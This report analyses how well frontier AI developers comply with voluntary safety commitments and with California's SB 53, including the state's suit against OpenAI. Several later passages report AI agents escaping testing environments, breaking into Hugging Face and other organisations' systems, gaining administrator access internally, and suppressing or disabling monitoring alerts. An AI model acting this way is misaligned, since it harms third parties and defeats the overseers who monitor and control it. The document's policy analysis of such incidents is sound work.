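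Liability has gaps where a reporting or testing rule would be most useful. A near miss causes no injuries to sue over, and a large enough catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. Once damages exceed what a company can pay, a bigger disaster doesn't increase the amount it expects to pay. At mid-year Anthropic held roughly $132 billion in cash and investments it could sell quickly, according to Muppidi and Hirsch.

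Customers could impose a cost much sooner. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. If the five spend similar amounts, losing one would cost roughly $3.4 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. A company that sells to banks or hospitals has reason to avoid that risk, though it is unclear whether a customer would leave over a missed safety test.

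Listed firms also face scrutiny from investors. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its market value reached about $2 trillion, so a 1 percent fall in the share price would erase about $20 billion. Shimshack describes research by Konar and Cohen that linked poor environmental performance to lower company valuations and found that firms reduced toxic releases after their share prices fell.

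But shareholders would have limited power to direct the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and an independent trust could choose a majority of the board. This would protect managers from investors who want faster releases and from those who want more caution.

Employees can raise the chance of detection, especially if the law protects those who report violations. Suppose 50 people know about a violation and each has an independent 3 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78 percent. If only three people know, it is 9 percent. A developer can therefore hide a violation known to a few people much more easily than it can skip a testing program that dozens of engineers expected to run. The calculation is optimistic if colleagues influence each other's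 decisions to report, or if they all own shares that would lose value in a scandal.

Having few firms to oversee also helps the regulator. Short, Toffel and colleagues report that regulators usually have far too few resources for the firms they oversee, and that many firms face almost no chance of enforcement. An agency with five developers could give each one a permanent team. The developers could also afford to comply. A compliance department costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. In Shimshack and Ward's data, smaller mills were more likely to violate. Frontier developers also employ lawyers to know the rules, and Shimshack cites a survey of Danish livestock farmers in which those who knew the rules well had compliance levels 28 percent higher than those who did not.

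Finally, a developer might obey a mild law to avoid a stricter one. Shimshack reviews a similar theory, in which firms cut pollution voluntarily to keep the public from pressing for regulation. He considers the evidence suggestive but not definitive.

### Where the case for high compliance is weak

Reporters and investors can see a highly visible company's product launches and quarterly losses, but they cannot see much of what a safety rule covers, such as whether the company ran a dangerous-capability test properly or left an alarming result out of its report.

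The regulator would have much the same problem because it would rely heavily on what developers disclosed. The paper mills also reported on themselves, but inspectors could sample the wastewater, and employees who falsified reports risked prison. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present, which suggests the reports were reasonably honest. An AI regulator has no equally simple way to check a developer's report by measurement. If it records violations only when developers disclose them, the most secretive developer could have the best official record.

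Models that a developer uses only internally are the hardest to check. Outside researchers can test a public model and may notice that its safety report is missing, but they may not know that an internal model exists. If a regulator would detect 90% of skipped tests on public models but only 10% on internal ones, the fine for skipping a test on an internal model would have to be nine times as large to deter equally well. This gap is serious because a developer may use its most capable model internally for some time before releasing it.

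Competition increases what a firm gains by violating a rule. Anthropic had $70.7 billion in purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is slightly more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company needs to keep growing, raise more money or draw on its cash. It had also returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). For a company in this position, a compliance delay that lets a rival take customers is expensive.

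Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly favored slower development. When the company listed its shares, he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Such a promise gives the company another reason to comply, because a later violation would be more embarrassing. But the payments on its computing contracts are still due on schedule, and the promise is not evidence of how less cautious rivals will behave.

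The developers' size may also discourage a regulator from using its strongest penalties. Shimshack and Ward (2019) note that sanctions expose regulators to political pressure from industry, communities and politicians. Suspending a widely used model would disrupt thousands of customers, and a very large fine could endanger suppliers that had built data centers for the developer. An article in ProMarket describes a similar problem with fines that might bankrupt a firm. Officials who fear the wider damage set lower fines, and firms that expect this can borrow more to make a heavy fine even harder to impose. Anthropic's total commitments of $900.9 billion could unintentionally have a similar effect.

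These objections apply mainly to costly and hidden duties, so an analyst could still reasonably assume close to 100 percent compliance with visible ones, such as publishing frameworks. Making the same assumption for internal testing or incident reporting would require support other than the companies' fame.

### Why an average misleads when firms are few

Suppose six developers each have a 90 percent chance of complying in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all six comply is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. If each has a 95 percent chance, the chance that all six comply is 74 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, each developer would need a chance above 99 percent.

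A 90 percent compliance rate among thousands of contractors means that close to 90 percent comply every year. The share can't be 90 percent in any year when there are only six developers, because either all six comply or at most five do (83 percent).

The developers are unlikely to make their decisions independently, because they compete for the same customers and watch the same regulator. The paper mills committed three times as many violations in January as in September, so something affected many of them at once. Violations also seem to have been concentrated in particular mills. If every mill had had an independent 2 percent chance of violating each month, only about 11 percent would have gone nine years without a violation, but 54 percent did.

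Shared pressure can change the result considerably without changing average compliance. Suppose all six developers comply in four years out of five, but in the fifth, during a race, each has only a 50 percent chance of complying. Average compliance is still 90 percent.

| How the six developers behave | Average compliance | Chance that all six comply | Chance that three or more violate |
|---|---|---|---|
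| Independent, 90 percent each | 90% | 53% | 1.6% |
| Independent, 95 percent each | 95% | 74% | 0.2% |
| Shared pressure, as described above | 90% | 80% | 13% |

Shared pressure makes a year of perfect compliance more likely, but it also makes a year of widespread violation about eight times as likely. A regulator might then have to punish half the industry at once, which would be politically harder than punishing one company. Firms that violate together can also profit from it. An article in Competition Policy International describes a cartel of vitamin makers that apparently earned more from price fixing than the billions of dollars it paid in fines and damages.

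Compliance by some developers could also make others more likely to violate the rule. If five developers wait 30 days before releasing their models, the sixth has more to gain from going first. In the extreme case, each developer violates the rule in 10 percent of years but never in the same year as another, and the chance that all six comply in a given year falls to 40 percent.

How much a rule's benefit changes when violations happen together depends on how the harm arises. If each developer's model separately adds the same small probability of a disaster, the risks roughly add up, so 90 percent average compliance gives about 90 percent of the full benefit whether or not the violations happen together.

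The average compliance rate is the wrong measure when one violation is enough to cause the whole harm. Suppose all six developers can build a model that would help someone make a biological weapon. A single careless release would make that help available to everyone, even if the other five developers complied. The benefit formula must then replace the compliance rate with the probability that all six comply, which is 53 percent if they act independently and 80 percent in the example of shared pressure.

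As in the example of the dirtiest of the 100 plants, the average compliance rate is a poor measure of the risk covered when one developer is well ahead. If the leader's model accounts for 60 percent of the risk and only the leader violates the rule, 83 percent of firms comply but only 40 percent of the risk is covered.

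## How well have AI developers kept voluntary commitments?

AI developers have usually kept their promises to publish something, but their record is weaker on promises that would give outsiders broad access or stop a release. The most detailed study found public evidence for about half of what 16 companies promised the White House, and for about three-quarters of what the leading developers promised. Those percentages measure what companies disclosed, so an analyst can't use them directly as compliance rates. Several developers have also since weakened their promise to pause development, which could have been the most burdensome to keep.

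### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- have testers attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming)
- share information about risks with governments and each other
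- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them
- report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail
- do research on risks to society
- support work on society's greatest challenges, such as climate change

They said they would keep to these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

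Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. The commitments were too vague to score as written, so they turned phrases from the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to reward outsiders became two indicators: whether the company offers bounties, contests or prizes, and whether its existing bounty program covers AI systems.

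A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found a document in which it showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used only what the company itself had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

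Each company's total is the share of the 30 indicators it satisfied, so commitments with more indicators count for more. Public reporting has seven indicators and the security of model weights has three. A company that satisfied every indicator except those three would still score 90 percent.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13 percent). The average is 53.3 percent in the published text and 54 percent in the abstract.

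| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| All other signatories | 10 | 40.7% |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for developers of the most capable models. Its six members are all the July 2023 signatories except Inflection, which scored 37 percent.

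Early signatories had slightly more time to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues doubt this explains the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months. They suspect the commitments fitted the early group's existing business better. Some later signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, are not known mainly for training models, so protecting model weights may have had little relevance to them.

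The two groups' commitments also differed slightly in which models they covered. The July text covered only models more powerful than all those then available, including GPT-4, while the September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. On a literal reading, the July commitments didn't apply to a signatory whose models never surpassed GPT-4.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI averaged 77 percent, which is more relevant to a federal rule on frontier developers than the average of all 16 companies. That figure still omits xAI, which trains the Grok models and never signed the commitments.

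### Which promises companies kept

The scores vary more between promises than between the leading companies. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps market the models. All 16 also received credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's model-testing body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, under agreements that let the institute test their models. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list.

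Companies scored highest on marking AI-made content, averaging 92 percent, but many got full marks because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent. Companies averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

Security of model weights averaged 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two of the three indicators. (The paper's text also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but that can't be right. With 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average could not exceed 21 percent.)

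As the deterrence model predicts, companies scored best on commitments that were cheap to keep and easy to observe. But the scoring method would produce the same pattern even if every company protected its model weights perfectly without disclosing that it did.

A yes-or-no score also doesn't show how well a company kept a commitment. In 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work and thought most of them were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bounty programs that excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The commitment was vague enough that these programs arguably still complied.

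Stein-Perlman also noted that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments named. Meta replied that it didn't test for self-replication specifically but did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. Whether Meta's promise counts as broken depends on whether the scorer accepts those tests as a reasonable substitute.

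OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week in 2024, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. The study still gave OpenAI credit for internal red-teaming because it recorded only whether a company tested, not whether the testing was long enough.

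### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The voluntary promise closest to the proposed federal rule is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies that signed agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so keeping this promise required little new work from them.

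The latest broad check is the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts graded them.

Five of the nine companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had signed the Seoul commitments, so their frameworks were almost 16 months late. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Z.ai did, but the reviewers criticized it for leaving its strategy on the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance.

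The publication rate is 56 percent for all nine companies and 100 percent for the five American ones, which are the most likely targets of a US rule. The American rate supports assuming nearly full compliance with a duty to publish. But the American companies were also preparing for deadlines in new state and European laws, and the Future of Life Institute links their latest updates to those deadlines, so some of what looks like voluntary compliance may have been early compliance with the law.

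The reviewers thought much less of what the frameworks contained.

| Developer | Grade for its framework | A weakness the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | It will only consider a pause, depending on what competitors do |
| OpenAI | C+ | Leaders can override the internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C | No clear authority to halt a release, and no audit |
| Meta | C− | Undisclosed thresholds, and no board power over releases |
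| xAI | D | No procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision on release |

xAI has formally complied by publishing a framework with thresholds, but the framework offers little protection because it doesn't require any action when a model crosses one. An analyst counting published frameworks would give xAI the same score as Anthropic.

The promise to test models has a similar weakness, because a test completed before public release could still come too late if the danger is that a model escapes control inside the company. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it acknowledged that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

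Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades are not compliance rates, because a company could keep every promise it had made and still get a poor grade. The experts graded against their own view of good practice, chose their own weights for the 37 indicators, and considered some things the companies never promised. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another is whether it completed the institute's survey.

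The index is more useful for ranking developers and tracking them over time. It puts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the same order as the White House study, except that the top two are reversed. Both studies relied mainly on what the companies disclosed, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they had used different sources.

### How developers changed their promises

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to unilaterally pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. The Future of Life Institute describes the new text as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers thought this retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry.

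Other developers have made similar changes. The reviewers found that OpenAI's updated framework let the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had effectively dropped its earlier commitments to pause, and that Meta had weakened its own. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) took these findings to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

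The developers' implicit defense is that a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify. Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would also support a pause. But the proposals didn't define what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

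The defense is plausible. A company that abandons a promise because its rivals never made one might well obey a law that binds them all, so the withdrawn pledges are weak evidence that Anthropic or Google would defy a federal rule. They are much stronger evidence against treating voluntary promises as permanent in the baseline. An analyst who had counted Anthropic's pledge as existing protection in 2025 would have had to remove it a year later.

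Compliance is also hard to score when developers rewrite their promises. Suppose a developer promises in January to pause if a model becomes dangerous enough, deletes the promise in June, and crosses that danger threshold in July without pausing. The developer has complied fully with its July framework but broken the most important promise in its January one.

The FRONTIER Act's annual audits would check each developer against its own framework. A developer could therefore remove a promise to pause and still pass its audit, unless the regulators' minimum requirements for frameworks covered pausing.

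### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI each made a promise about outside access in September 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not intended. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. After that, on September 12, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to give outsiders "employee-like access" to his company's systems.

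Anthropic has largely kept its promise. In October it gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and nearly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

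Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that it named Accenture, a consulting firm it would pay directly and already ran a joint business group with. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not seem to have the same access as METR, which UA.News describes as the only evaluator so far in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers.

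OpenAI's program came later and is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo looks for signs that models work covertly against their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, and that it may publicly explain the limits of its access.

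| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of internal risk-assessment staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems for four agreed questions |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | No veto, and removals only in narrow categories | Two public reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

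Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In the same article, OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

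The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the program fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems right for the first phase. OpenAI has brought in independent evaluators as promised, but has not so far kept its promise to treat them much like employees. A yes-or-no indicator for "embedded evaluators" would give Anthropic and OpenAI the same mark.

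There is also a dispute over whether OpenAI's staff feel free to talk to outsiders. In October the company fired three employees who had worked on safety. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. It also promised to give details of its assessors within weeks, and did so.

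Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from speaking up. In the earlier example of 50 people who know of a violation, halving each person's chance of reporting it would cut the chance that anyone does from 78 percent to 53 percent.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. The companies agreed to monitor models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee review compliance.

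The companies did not set dates until two months later, at a meeting with officials on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for internal controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim to" hold the board review by then. All of these dates fall after the meeting, so the accord does not yet have a record of compliance.

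OpenAI has started on one part of it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's announcement of the four assessors, which says the program supports its commitments under the accord. That claim is probably fair, because the accord requires much less than Altman had pledged. A developer could hire an auditor for a narrow review and still meet it.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by including dates, an outside auditor and a board review. Wang and colleagues had criticized the 2023 commitments for having no mechanism to monitor whether companies carried them out, and recommended precise promises that the public could verify. The accord still has no penalties, and each company chooses its own auditor. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators face potential conflicts of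 interest and have no uniform rules.

### What the scores can prove

Scores based on public evidence are a poor measure of what companies did, and they can be too high or too low. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a program to detect insider threats, so the score for that indicator was one company in 16, but anywhere from one to all 16 could have had such a program. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, and describing their security in detail could make them easier to attack.

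Scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for helpful steps even when their other behavior conflicted with those steps. For example, they credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that official company reports were truthful. An analyst therefore can't treat a published score as a minimum, either.

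Vague wording adds another source of error. The two scorers in the White House study initially agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 76 percent. That is roughly halfway between perfect agreement and the 240 or so expected if each had said yes to about half of the pairs at random. Trained researchers with the same documents disagreed this often about whether a company kept its word, so a regulator and a developer could easily do so too, unless the rule is much more precise than the commitments.

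Even a perfect measure of promise-keeping might overstate how well developers would obey a law, because companies choose what to promise. Suppose a developer makes ten promises, six of which describe things it already does. If it keeps those six and one of the other four, it has kept 70 percent of its promises but only 25 percent of those that required new conduct. A regulatory impact analysis would credit a federal rule only with new conduct, so 25 percent is the relevant figure. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report whether they had changed their behavior after making a commitment.

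Companies may become even more selective about what they promise. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale advised them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these matched what they were telling Congress and regulators. The firm expects more congressional investigations, in which a broken promise would be awkward (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). A company that takes this advice will tend to promise what it is already sure of doing, so its compliance record will improve without any change in its conduct.

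The companies that sign are also self-selected. xAI made no commitments in 2023 and has one of the weakest frameworks, but a federal rule would apply equally to xAI and Anthropic.

On the other hand, developers may comply with a law more often than they kept their voluntary commitments. Nobody could fine a company for ignoring the 2023 commitments, and some documents may have been missing only because no one had asked for them. A reporting rule would require those documents. It would also bind competitors, which would remove the developers' main reason for weakening their promises to pause. A developer could still try to weaken the law through lobbying or the courts, but it couldn't remove a legal duty by revising its own policy.

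These biases differ from one duty to another. The voluntary record and the low cost of publishing a framework both suggest nearly full compliance with that duty by American developers. The voluntary record contains little about protecting model weights, so it can't support a high or a low rate. The evidence on open-ended access by outsiders covers only a few months and two companies, one of which has so far given less access than it promised. Pledges to pause development may never have been clearly tested, because four developers weakened theirs first.

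## What have the first binding frontier AI laws shown?

The first binding laws have produced good evidence about compliance with only one duty. The leading American developers do publish safety frameworks, but almost nothing is public about whether they follow them or report incidents. California's SB 53, the main state law, keeps incident reports confidential and lets each developer write much of the standard it must meet. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over alleged safety failures, but the suit's main claims rest on older, broader laws, and no court has ruled on those claims.

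### What SB 53 requires

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) uses the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

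| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Follow that framework | Large developers | At all times | No outsider routinely |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers | By the time of release | The public |
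| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State officials or, for the 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police |
| Summarize assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | State officials, in confidence |

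The basic transparency report covers matters such as a model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all of this in a system card, the document developers often publish with a new model, so the duty may require little new work. Only a release to third parties triggers the report. For a model that stays inside the company, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential summaries instead.

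Under SB 53, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 doesn't increase penalties for each day a violation continues.

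This penalty doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers. A startup that trained a frontier model with investors' money would have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but it would face no SB 53 penalty if it did neither. A company whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. Even a perfect compliance record among large developers would therefore be weak evidence of how a fast-growing newcomer behaves.

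In SB 53, California's legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency and that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. It did not claim that disclosure would be enough to prevent a disaster. An analyst who found full compliance with the law would still need separate evidence that it made models safer.

### When developers write their own standard

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using models internally. But the law doesn't set the thresholds or prescribe the safeguards, so whether a given action breaks the law can depend on what the developer committed to in its framework.

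Suppose three developers each find that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and each releases it the next day without adding safeguards.

| What the developer's framework promises | Does the release breach the framework? |
|---|---|
| It will not release such a model until an outside tester approves the safeguards | Yes |
| It will consider a delay, taking competitors' releases into account | Only if it never considered one |
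| It will measure the capability and publish the result | Not if it published the result |

If the second developer did consider a delay and the third published its result, two of the three complied, a rate of 67 percent. If the first developer had written a vaguer framework, the rate would have been 100 percent with the same three models on the market. A rise in the compliance rate under a law like this could therefore mean that developers behaved better or that they promised less in their frameworks.

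The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because precise commitments are easier to breach and a breach can now lead to a penalty. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing. The timing doesn't show that the law prompted the change, and competition explains it at least as well.

SB 53 does make such changes visible, because a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the earlier example of a developer that deleted its promise to pause in June and crossed its danger threshold in July, the public would learn about the deletion and the stated reason, but it might learn too late, because 30 days is long enough to release a model. The law also leaves unclear whether the old or the new version binds the developer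 during those 30 days.

The ban on false statements depends less on what the developer chose to promise. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not make one about its compliance with its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A developer that knowingly and falsely told the public that staff supervised every dangerous test could violate the ban even if its framework never mentioned supervision, but the ban is useful only if someone finds out that the statement was false.

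SB 53 does not require an audit. A framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but nobody has to check whether the developer followed the framework. California's Attorney General therefore has to learn about a breach from an investigation, a published document or someone inside the company. The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits to check whether developers followed their frameworks.

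The law bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In the earlier example of 50 people who know about a violation, the chance of at least one report would fall from 78 percent to 26 percent if only ten of them felt safe enough to consider reporting.

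### Which incidents developers must report

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. In the text that GovBuddy reproduces, there are four types:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
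- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior

Under this definition, a developer can lose control of a model many times without having to report anything. OpenAI told the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. News accounts of the best-known case, the attack on Hugging Face, describe no deaths or injuries. If the same is true of the other cases, none was reportable as a loss of control, and OpenAI could have complied without reporting any of them.

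Some incidents might instead count as deception, the fourth type. OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That resembles the fourth type, but OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents used deception and the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgment first, and outsiders can't check it because the reports are exempt from California's public records law.

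The 15-day deadline also makes compliance rates hard to interpret, because it starts when the developer discovers the incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. A developer that detects ten incidents and reports nine on time has a compliance rate of 90 percent. One with weak monitoring that detects two and reports both on time has a rate of 100 percent, although it may know far less about what its models are doing.

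Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months after they occurred, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. These delays suggest that an analyst shouldn't treat the absence of public reports as evidence that nothing happened. They don't establish a violation, because SB 53 requires a confidential report to the state, not a public announcement, and many of the breakouts may not have qualified.

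### What is known about compliance so far

The evidence is best for the duty to publish a framework. All five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's July index had published one. They had reasons besides SB 53 to publish, so the 100 percent rate doesn't measure how much the California law changed.

Even that figure depends on which companies are counted. The index left out Amazon and Microsoft, which may also meet SB 53's thresholds. The law's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention where a company is based, and Alibaba Cloud had not published a framework. If one of Alibaba Cloud's models exceeds the computing threshold and California can enforce the law against the company, five of six companies complied, or 83 percent. Regulators writing a US rule would also have to decide how it applies to foreign developers before anyone could calculate a compliance rate.

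There is no comparable figure for incident reports. Beginning January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized, aggregated annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The Attorney General must start publishing a similar summary of whistleblower reports on the same date.

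The annual report may still be hard to interpret. If the office reports three incidents, developers may have reported all three that occurred or three out of 30. A higher number the following year could mean that models became more dangerous, or that developers became more honest or improved their monitoring. To calculate a compliance rate from these reports, an analyst would need to know how many incidents developers should have reported.

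### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. Reuters describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. The state chiefly alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that its testing was secure.

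In its complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI's agents accessed or attacked targets other than Hugging Face: code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information. It further alleges that a group of experimental agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and obtained administrator-level access to critical ones. The state attributes all this to a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

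The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, it covers OpenAI's allegedly misleading statements about safety and its agents' unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. To win on the statements, the state would have to show that what OpenAI told people differed from what it did, which is close to the test for a false statement under SB 53.

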